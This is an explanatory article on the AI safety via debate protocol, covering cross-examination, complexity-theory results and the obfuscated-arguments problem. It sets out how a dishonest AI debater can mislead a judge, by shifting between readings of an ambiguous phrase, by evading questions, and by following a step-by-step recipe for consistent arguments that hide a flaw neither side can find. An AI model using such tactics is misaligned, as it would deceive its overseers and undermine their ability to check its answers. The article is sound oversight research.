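# Why consistency enforcement does not defeat obfuscated arguments in debate

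## How debate works and what consistency enforcement adds

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) decides who won, and the training process rewards the winner. Some versions add a rule that a debater who contradicts itself loses, which catches liars who change their story. A liar can still win under this rule, roughly because a long, consistent argument can contain a mistake that nobody in the debate, including the liar, knows how to find.

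Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep giving AI systems accurate feedback once people can no longer check their work. Developers often train models by having people rate their output. *Writeup*, a February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist soon learns that lazy and wrong answers earn money if they look good. Debate is meant to fix this incentive by giving an equally knowledgeable expert a reason to object.

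According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), debate has become the leading scalable oversight protocol, though most of the positive results come from experiments in which the judge could not see the reference material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that results also depend on whether the judge is a human or a weaker AI model.

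### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater always has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate, and the hope is that it has learned to open with answers that survive attack.

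Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and if the debate stopped there Bob would win. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side sees nothing further that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of argument to its end rather than listing every consideration, such as the beaches, the season and the price.

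Alice may not abandon that line of argument halfway. If she chose to defend Alaska and then answers Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. So debate had a kind of consistency rule from the beginning.

### One path through the argument tree

The full reason for an answer is a tree in which each claim rests on subclaims, down to leaves that a judge can decide directly. The tree may be far too big for anyone to read, but Irving and colleagues argue that the judge needs to see only one path down it, provided that strong opponents chose the path. Similarly, the correct first move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between two professionals still gives an amateur evidence about which moves were good.

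In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a liar claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. The debate then recurses, meaning that one disputed subclaim becomes the subject of the next round. If the liar concedes that 4 primes lie between 11 and 20, which is true, they must claim that 5 lie between 1 and 10.

| Round | The liar's claim | How the liar supports it | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
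| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 5 up to 10, plus 4 from 11 to 20 | 4 and 4 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 3 up to 5, plus 2 between 5 and 10 | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | the judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 1 |

The judge never looks at the numbers from 11 to 20, but can still decide the debate by checking one leaf. If the claimed parts add up to a false total, at least one part is false. The honest debater can therefore pick a false subclaim at every step until it reaches a false leaf. If the opening claim is true and its defender gives only true subclaims, every branch the opponent can pick leads to a true leaf.

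The amount of work debate saves the judge grows quickly with the size of the range. Counting the primes among the first 2<sup>100</sup> numbers by inspection would require testing about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers. A debate that halves the range each round reaches a single number after 100 rounds, and by then the judge has done some additions and tested whether one number is prime.

Ordinary arguments can have the same structure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use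 differs from the documentation. A person can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

This relies on the honest debater knowing which branch to challenge. If it had challenged the count from 11 to 20 in the first round above, the judge would have found 4 primes there, as the liar said, and the liar would have won with a false total. That mistake is easy to avoid with only twenty numbers. But in a tree with a single false leaf beneath twenty two-way splits, an honest debater who can only guess at each split would reach the false leaf about once in a million debates.

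Irving and colleagues recognized that a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies the opponent cannot refute. They proposed matching the two in strength, which is easy when both are copies of the same model. Matching does not help, though, when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument.

### Cross-examination

The 2018 game put few limits on what debaters could write. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters used this freedom to dodge questions, so the researchers made the recursion explicit. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each writes an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and may then object to parts of the other's argument. Debaters either concede or challenge each objection to their own argument, and one of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round. When no challenged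 objection is left, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge rules on the last round, and that ruling decides the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues had not settled how to choose among several challenged objections, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. An honest debater who objects to a sound step therefore gives the dishonest debater a round they can win, so objecting to everything does not work. The judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any point both accept counts as true, and a debater caught lying loses. A contradiction is therefore worth exposing even when it concerns something small.

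Explicit rounds made another trick more visible. A liar could write something ambiguous and decide what it meant after learning which part of its argument was under attack. In the example about counting primes, the liar claims in round 2 that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". If the range excludes 5, the claim is false, because only 7 qualifies. If the range includes 5, the claim is true, but the liar has already counted 5 among the 3 primes up to 5, so the parts no longer support a total of 5. The liar would want to use the first reading when the sum is attacked and the second when the count is attacked.

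Cross-examination removes that choice. Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask a question of up to 200 characters about any earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, saved right after writing it, answers in at most 200 characters without knowing which branch the debate took afterwards. The questioner can then quote the exchange to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until someone quotes from it.

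In the example, the honest debater asks the liar to define "between 5 and 10" using less-than, greater-than and equals signs. The liar answers that it means greater than 5 and less than or equal to 10. The parts then cover the range without overlap, so the honest debater knows to challenge the count. If the liar had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the step from the parts to the total.

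A debater may ask copies of the opponent the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and show the judge only the most useful answer. If each copy independently gives the damaging answer with probability *p*, the questioner gets it at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which is about 89% for a liar who slips one time in five. Answering at random doesn't protect the liar either, because the questioner will probably get two answers that conflict. The liar may question copies of the honest debater in the same way, so the honest debater has to answer consistently as well as truthfully.

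Saving a copy of an AI model is straightforward, but human debaters can't be copied. So for human debates, *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes having a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the statement in question give the answer instead.

The one experiment in the 2018 proposal gives a first indication of how much a consistency rule can add. An honest player and a liar saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was an image classifier that identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4% of games. When the liar had to name one wrong digit in advance and stick to it, the honest player won 88.9%. With four pixels, the rule raised the honest player's win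 rate from 59.7% to 85.2%.

Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because the judge compares two digits instead of ten when the liar has committed to an answer. The game was also small enough that both players could simulate thousands of continuations per move, so the honest player had a fair chance of finding a good reply if one existed. The experiment supports consistency rules in a setting where refutations are comparatively easy to find.

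### The terms of the theory

Irving and colleagues also gave debate a mathematical form, by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm *H*. In a debate of two moves about a question *q*, Alice states *x*, Bob replies *y*, and *H* outputs 1 if Alice has won. Alice has a winning opening exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

or in words, when there is some statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Longer debates add further layers of "there is" and "for every". Computer scientists sort questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them, and four of these classes come up in arguments about debate. "Polynomial" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

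- P: yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- MA (for Merlin and Arthur): questions for which an untrusted prover can send one proof of polynomial length, and a polynomial-time checker that may flip coins will judge it correctly with high probability.
- PSPACE: questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: questions whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly of exponential length, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

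The complexity class NEXP contains PSPACE, which contains P. With a judge in P and a polynomial number of moves, optimal play in the 2018 debate game gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination raises this to NEXP, which is a very large gain in theory.

A debate protocol needs to be both complete and sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines these properties for a debater who defends a claim against a critic. Completeness means that if the claim is correct, its defender can win by arguing honestly, whatever the critic does. Soundness means that if the claim is wrong, a dishonest defender cannot expect to win against an honest critic. Soundness alone is not enough, because a protocol that rejected every claim would be sound but useless.

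The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call too strong an assumption. Real systems are bounded debaters. They have limited computation and may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. For them, "every possible reply *y*" means only every reply that Bob can find. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, even with cross-examination. Those are the conclusions whose supporting argument is short enough for a debater to write out in full.

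## The case that cross-examination exposes dishonest arguments

In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination could block the main way dishonest debaters were still winning. Any argument for a false conclusion contains a mistake. A dishonest debater can hide the mistake by staying vague, but cross-examination makes them fill in the details before they learn which ones the honest debater will attack.

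### One phrase with two meanings

In its simplest form, the liar's trick uses an ambiguous claim X to support a false conclusion Y. The liar asserts that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is true on one reading and implies Y only on another, which is false. The liar defends the true reading if the honest debater disputes X, and switches to the false one if the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

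They ran into the trick in practice debates about physics puzzles. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside.)

The water does not spill over. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing some air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the bubble takes up 200 millilitres, all below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 900 millilitres of water, 700 with ice and 200 with air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 900 millilitres of ice are under water. The total displacement is the same, so the water level doesn't change.

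If "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone, it increases, but an increase makes the water spill over only if the phrase refers to the ice and the air together. The phrase "between 5 and 10" in the prime-counting debate is ambiguous in the same way.

| Phrase | Reading | Is the liar's claim true? | Would it support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the iceberg's displacement" increases | ice only | Yes, from 700 to 900 ml | No, the total may not have changed |
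| "the iceberg's displacement" increases | ice and air | No, it stays at 900 ml | Yes, the water would rise |
| 2 primes "between 5 and 10" | includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, the liar has already counted 5 |
| 2 primes "between 5 and 10" | excludes 5 | No, only 7 | Yes, the parts would add up to 5 |

The judge can't rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. They have little room to write and often have to use concepts that are new to the judge. Debate also separates a small piece of an argument from the context that made its meaning clear. Even "the displacement due to the iceberg" has more readings than the table shows. It could mean the volume of ice under water or the larger volume that the ice's weight pushes aside, and it could include displaced air as well as water.

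Without cross-examination, the honest debater can ask the liar to clarify, or can tell the judge that the liar used the phrase differently in an earlier round. Both use up the judge's limited attention. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch did not work reliably even for volume and displacement, which are fairly easy concepts, and they expected it to work less well for harder ones. If the debaters can't fully define the phrase in the text that the judge has time to read, the liar can still choose between at least two readings.

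### Commit or contradict

Cross-examination lets the honest debater settle what X means before deciding which part of the argument to challenge. The case that this defeats the dishonest debater has five premises.

1. To support a false conclusion, a debater has to make specific claims, and on any single reading of those claims at least one part of the argument is false.
2. The copy that answers a question does not know which branch the debate took, so it cannot fit its answer to that branch.
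3. Copies of the dishonest debater either agree on one reading or give conflicting answers.
4. If they agree on one reading, the honest debater can find the part of the argument which that reading makes false, and challenge it.
5. If they give conflicting answers, the honest debater can show the contradiction to the judge, and the dishonest debater loses.

It follows that the dishonest debater loses either way.

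In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step concluding that the water spills over, because that step requires the total displacement to increase. If they usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The copies might also refuse to answer or reject both options. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question to address the complaint, and quote the exchange if the copies kept evading.

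This example needs only one question. Barnes and colleagues expected the method to extend to arguments with many unclear terms, because a debater who may be questioned about any detail has to work out the whole argument at the start. They called this reasoning "hand-wavy". They thought debaters could also use cross-examination to establish claims they both accept before the main debate, and to make an opponent take a position on a subject it has been avoiding.

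The idea still appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report that describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate so far and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. Erasing a language model's memory only requires leaving the earlier messages out of its input.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In the mathematical version of the ambiguity problem, Barnes and colleagues use a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that changes its memory one small step at a time. The machine runs for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, too many for anyone to write down, and its state (everything in its memory at a given moment) is longer than the text of the debate. The dishonest debater claims that the machine starts in state A and ends in state C, when it ends in some other state.

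If the states were short, ordinary debate could settle this. As Irving and colleagues pointed out, the dishonest debater could write down the state halfway through, and the debate could then keep halving the computation, just as it halved the range in the prime count. This works even for an exponential number of steps, but only if the debaters can write each state down in full.

Ordinary debate can't get around that limit. A computer with about as much memory as the transcript takes up could work out who wins by trying every possible debate one at a time, backtracking at the end of each. A debate with a polynomial-length transcript therefore can't decide anything outside PSPACE.

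With long states, the debaters can only describe each state loosely. This isn't yet a problem in the first round, where both sides know exactly which states A and C are. Barnes and colleagues take it that only one midpoint follows from A and only one leads to C. Those two midpoints differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit. If the answer fits the midpoint that follows from A, the mistake is in the second half, and if it fits the midpoint that leads to C, the mistake is in the first half. (The February writeup has these two the wrong way round, apparently by accident.)

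In the next round, the debaters argue about a stretch whose start, middle and end are all loosely described. Exponentially many versions of the middle may fit some version of the start, and exponentially many others may fit some version of the end, even though no version of the middle fits both. No reasonable number of questions will let the honest debater work out which half is wrong. This is the iceberg trick with exponentially many readings instead of two.

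Cross-examination gets around this as follows.

1. The honest debater may question copies of the dishonest debater saved at the very beginning, before anyone has chosen a branch.
2. Any such copy can answer a question like "what is bit *i* of the state at time *k*?" Suppose that for every bit, the copies give one of the two values more than half the time. Taken together, the favoured values make up a complete state S<sub>*k*</sub> for every time *k*. The dishonest debater has in effect committed to a full history of the computation, although nobody has written it down.
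3. The history starts in the right state and ends in the wrong one, so at least one step in it must break the machine's rules.
4. In each round, the honest debater challenges a half that contains a broken step. After *n* rounds, the debate is about one step, from S<sub>*j*</sub> to S<sub>*j*+1</sub>.
5. A single step of a Turing machine involves only a few bits, so the dishonest debater can now state them in full and the judge can read them.
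6. If those bits match the history, the judge sees a step that breaks the rules. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater puts the question about that bit to the copies from the beginning. Each copy gives the original value with probability above one half, so ten copies produce at least one contradiction more than 99.9% of the time.

Barnes and colleagues spell out only the case where the copies favour one value for every bit. In the other case, the liar's copies answer some questions at random, and repeating those questions exposes that too.

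The example is a computation that runs from start to finish, but NEXP also includes questions whose "yes" answers can be verified with an exponentially long proof. The same method works for these because a debater can commit to the bits of a proof as well as the bits of a state. An honest debater with a valid proof can answer every question about it truthfully, and the opponent will find no bad step.

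*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a July 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, explains what such a result means. A training method reaches a complexity class if a polynomial-time judge has some strategy under which every optimal model answers every question in the class correctly. The judge may be unable to verify a given answer, and relies on knowing that the model is optimal.

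A reader of Hubinger's post objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on such hard problems, so a proof about optimal play doesn't show that any real system is safe. Another replied that such proofs are still useful, just as it is reassuring to know that a learning algorithm would find the best policy given unlimited data and computation. The reply is reasonable if nearly optimal debaters behave much like optimal ones. Irving and colleagues had already worried in 2018 that this might not hold. They said that real systems can only approximate optimal play and that their hope for honesty near the optimum was far from a solid argument.

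Later work strengthened the theoretical case for cross-examination when debaters have limited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, studied computations of manageable length in which some steps depend on human judgement. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. With cross-examination, the judge's time depends mainly on the length of a single question to a human, instead of growing roughly in proportion to the memory the computation uses.

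In this protocol, the honest debater finds the mistake by running the same computation and comparing it with the opponent's. This works because both debaters have the same instructions and enough time to follow them. The theorem therefore supports cross-examination on questions where the honest debater can redo the opponent's work, a much smaller set than NEXP.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used cross-examination on a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. If a computation involves chance, a liar can pick the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. To prevent this, each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the remainder to decide the random outcome. If either number is random, so is the remainder, and neither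 side can control it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins at least three times in five, provided that small errors in individual judgements can't change the final answer much. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result increases the honest side's advantage.

The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a function that a circuit of size *s* can compute, a judge can reach the right decision by inspecting log(*s*) + 3 bits of the transcript. If the logarithm is to base 2, that is 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. The judge's reading time therefore need not limit debate, as long as the debaters can steer the argument to the right place.

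### Two premises about the debaters

The Turing-machine argument depends on two assumptions about the debaters, both needed at step 4, where the honest debater picks which half to challenge.

**The case assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw once the argument is fixed.** This fails for some arguments that are too long for either debater to check. After the liar has committed to a history of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, the honest debater still has to know where a broken step is. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the honest debater could "easily zoom in on the flaw", which is true if the debater has unlimited computation. It is also true in the iceberg and primes examples, where the argument has only a few parts and pinning down the meaning makes the mistake obvious.

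**Each debater knows what the other knows.** The history in step 2 exists only as the answers that copies would give if asked. The honest debater can't ask about every bit of every state, so it has to know most of the answers already. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the debaters copies of each other. The honest debater then knows any answer the dishonest debater would give consistently, and knows how likely each answer is when the dishonest debater's answers would vary.

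Being copies doesn't guarantee this, though, because two copies of a model might each spend their computation on their own side of the case and learn little about the other's. To narrow that gap, Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater that can interpret its opponent's activations can tell that the opponent doesn't believe the argument. But if the opponent hasn't located the mistake either, its activations won't reveal where it is.

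Human debaters can't read each other's minds, so Barnes and colleagues designed rules to approximate that ability. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the round in question. The opponent confirms the answer, and the two replay the debate from there. If they reach the end without going back again, each must have been able to predict every answer they needed, so the effect is the same as if both had committed in advance. The rule relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever.

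Another version uses teams of two. A debater who suspects that an opponent has changed their story can call for a test. The opponent's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the opponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this. A commenter on the writeup noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge would do better to call for the test, whether or not anyone had changed their story. This flaw in the human version doesn't affect a debate between models, because researchers can make real copies of them.

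### Doubts at the time

Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they supported this with worked examples and did not report win rates with and without it. They also acknowledged that "it seems possible that there's a dishonest strategy that breaks it".

Such a strategy would probably involve evasion. In one of their early debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what varying density meant and asked a new question in return. Cross-examination doesn't stop a debater from answering like this. The hope was that evasion would put a debater at a disadvantage, because if they refuse to say whether a claim is true and later rely on it, the honest debater can quote the refusal. That seems right for claims the liar needs, but the judge still has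 to decide whether a refusal is evasive or the question was a bad one.

They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A debater under cross-examination wants to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of it, but also wants to give the same answers as its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies, teammates lose if they play different moves, and teammates have no private way to coordinate. If a team always plays rock, the other team knows it and plays paper. If teammates choose at random, they match only one time in three. An honest debater can avoid the problem when a question has one true answer, because all its copies can give that answer. But many cross-examination questions are about what a phrase means, and these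 may have several acceptable answers. If there is no equilibrium, training could keep changing the debaters' strategies without settling on honesty.

The judge's assumption that one debater is perfectly honest could also cause trouble in training. Early on, both debaters may say false things, and a judge who looks only for a perfectly honest side gives neither of them a reason to become a little more honest. A commenter suggested that the problem might be partly self-correcting, because the debater who lies more often will usually get caught first. That depends on judges punishing lies about minor points, even though the liar will try to dismiss those points as irrelevant.

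Finally, they worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw, either by delaying and confusing the debate or by relying on an argument too long for anyone to follow. They called the second tactic the long computation problem and said they were working on it next. Under their rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so the dishonest debater might even win. It could make up a very large argument containing a small mistake and answer every question about it consistently, and the honest debater wouldn't know which part to attack.

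## The reply: a consistent argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters can often deliberately build arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them. Cross-examination can still make the dishonest debater commit to one argument, but the debater's answers may give no hint of which step is false.

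### Consistent and false

Suppose one of a ledger's 1,024 entries is £100 too high. The bank statement shows that the total is wrong, but the ledger is still consistent because its entries add up to that total. If an auditor asks the bookkeeper about entry 412 on ten different days, the bookkeeper reads out the same figure each time. This questioning would expose a bookkeeper who invents figures on the spot, but finding the wrong entry requires comparing the entries with the receipts.

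A set of answers is consistent if all of them could be true together in some possible situation, even if that situation isn't the real one. Logicians call such a set jointly satisfiable. A debater can therefore give a thousand answers that never conflict, even though one of them is false.

A false claim about numbers does contradict the basic rules of arithmetic. But the honest debater has to derive the contradiction before showing it to a judge, and that can be as hard as finding the flaw.

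Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument by four features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that following it downwards in any simple way will probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

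The first and last features can both hold, and people are often in this position. A physicist who sees plans for a perpetual motion machine knows that it won't work, because it would break conservation of energy, but finding the part that fails could take hours.

Irving and others had pointed out that the best play in a debate might require more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation, even in ordinary language.

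### One false leaf in 1,024

The clearest version uses formal logic. Suppose both debaters know that a claim F is false, and the dishonest debater has to defend it. It picks another claim, A, which both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies" in the logician's sense, so A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false. Because F is false, claim 2 is true exactly when A is false. One of the two claims must be false, but neither debater knows which.

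If the honest debater asks for support, the liar splits both claims again, using two more claims, B and C, that are also 50% likely to be true. It supports claim 1 with:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

It supports claim 2 with:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

There are now four leaves. If A, B and C are independent of each other, the possibilities are as follows.

| A | B | C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Probability |
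|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true | 1/4 |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** | 1/4 |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true | 1/4 |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true | 1/4 |

In the third row, for example, B is true and A is false, so B ⇒ A is false. Claim 1.2 has B ⇒ A as its premise, and an implication with a false premise is true. A ⇒ F is also true because A is false. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 both have A ⇒ F as their conclusion, so they are true as well.

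The liar can repeat this any number of times. To defend any claim P, it picks a new 50% claim Q and asserts Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, the first if Q is true and the second if Q is false. After ten levels of splitting, a false claim has become a tree with 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false. A debater who picks a branch at random at each level reaches the false leaf about 0.1% of the time.

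The honest debater can't attack the reasoning, because each pair of claims implies the claim above it. The leaves are also jointly satisfiable, since they would all be true if F, A, B, C and all the other claims were true.

The liar has to choose claims that keep the honest debater from reliably guessing which branch contains the false leaf. An honest debater who guesses right 60% of the time at each split finds the false leaf in only 0.6% of debates, but one who guesses right 90% of the time finds it in 35%. The claims also have to be hard for both sides to check. If the honest debater could look up A, it would know which half of the tree contained the false leaf, and nine more lookups, one for each remaining split, would lead it there.

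Nobody would hold a debate in quite this form. The longest leaf at the tenth level contains 1,535 letters standing for claims, so the judge would have trouble reading it, let alone deciding whether it was true. Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe for ordinary language:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
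3. Make sure that the subclaim would really support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Defend each of those two claims in the same way.

Suppose a liar has to argue that a new medicine caused a patient's rash, when both debaters know from a blood test that it didn't. The liar claims that the rash began within two days of the first dose, and that a rash which begins so soon must come from the medicine. Neither debater knows when the rash began. The first claim is false if it began later than that, and the second is false if it didn't. The liar can then support the first claim with another about what the nurse wrote down, and the second with another about how quickly other rashes appear.

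### Cross-examining the liar

Suppose the honest debater cross-examines the liar about the argument with 1,024 leaves. It puts each question to ten copies of the liar, all saved at the start of the debate.

1. It asks what the terms in F and A mean. All ten copies give the same definitions, so the liar can't use one meaning now and another later.
2. It asks whether A is true. All ten say yes.
3. It asks whether A implies F. All ten say yes again. Together, these answers imply F, which the liar has been claiming all along, so there is no contradiction.
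4. It asks whether B is true. The copies reply that they don't know and that their argument doesn't depend on it, since they claimed only that B implies A. The honest debater can't call this evasive, because the reply is correct and the honest debater doesn't know either.
5. It picks a leaf, say number 700, and asks whether it is true. All ten say yes. They would say the same about any other leaf.
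6. It asks which leaf they are least sure of. They answer that they are equally sure of all of them. This is true as well, since each leaf has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

All these answers would have been the same if the false leaf had been somewhere else in the tree, so the honest debater learns nothing from them about where it is. Each leaf still has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one as it had before the questions. More questions of this kind or more copies won't help.

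The honest debater still has to choose a branch. Suppose A is true, so the false leaf is somewhere under claim 2, but the honest debater guesses wrong and challenges claim 1. The liar is now defending a true claim, so it can answer every remaining question truthfully. After nine more rounds, the judge finds a true leaf and rules in the liar's favour.

Challenging both halves doesn't improve the odds. Under the February rules, the liar would then choose which challenge to pursue, but it would be guessing too.

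The honest debater knows that if A is true, then A ⇒ F is false. The December rules let it express this, because debaters give each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier claims in the same argument are true. The honest debater can therefore give A a probability of 50% and A ⇒ F a probability of 0% assuming A.

That describes the honest debater's position accurately, but the debate still has to go down one branch. If it goes down the second and A is false, the liar can reason validly from a false assumption to a false conclusion. According to Barnes and Christiano, a liar who repeats the recipe many times either ends up defending something true or collects many false claims that it is allowed to assume, which make a false conclusion easy to defend.

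Not knowing where the flaw is helps the liar, because even an honest debater who can read its activations won't find the location there.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said her team thought they had fixed an earlier problem, ambiguity, by changing the rules of debate. She counted obfuscated arguments among the problems that no rule change would fix, and thought these would need "a completely different approach".

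### A number neither side can factor

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, in which the liar has to argue that RSA-2048 is prime. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes.

Anyone with a computer can show that a composite number isn't prime without finding its factors. One simple test relies on the fact that if *N* is a prime greater than 2, then 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. For 7, this gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, which is 9 × 7 + 1. For 15, it gives 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 must have smaller factors, but the test doesn't identify them as 3 and 5. Tests like this are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, whereas the known ways of finding the factors are extremely slow.

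In the original example, the liar picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Both claims could be false, because one factor might lie on each side. Looking only for the smaller factor makes the example cleaner. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the liar needs only two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor from 2 to *X*.
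- RSA-2048 has no prime factor from *X* + 1 up to its square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. Only the smaller of its two factors is below its square root, so exactly one claim is false. The liar chooses *X* so that both debaters think the smaller factor is equally likely to be in either range.

The same argument for a small number is easy to refute. The number 8,051 is 83 × 97, and its square root is a little under 90. A liar might claim that it has no prime factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. The honest debater finds that 83 divides it, challenges the second claim and wins.

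For RSA-2048, the debate starts with about 10<sup>308</sup> candidate numbers and takes about 1,024 halvings to narrow them to one. At each halving, the honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could follow the false claims down to the factor and so factor RSA-2048.

Cross-examination does not help here, because every copy of the liar says that there is no factor in the first range, none in the second, and none in any smaller range. The honest debater can point out that this contradicts the test. The liar then replies that the proof behind the test contains a mistake, and that it can't find that mistake any more than the honest debater can find the factor. Barnes and Christiano used this argument as a simple illustration. They did not expect a judge to fall for it, because a short proof about a test looks so different from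 a search through 10<sup>308</sup> numbers.

The example still works because nobody is publicly known to have factored RSA-2048. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026, and estimated that factoring it would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, the largest RSA number factored so far. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring that number with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026.

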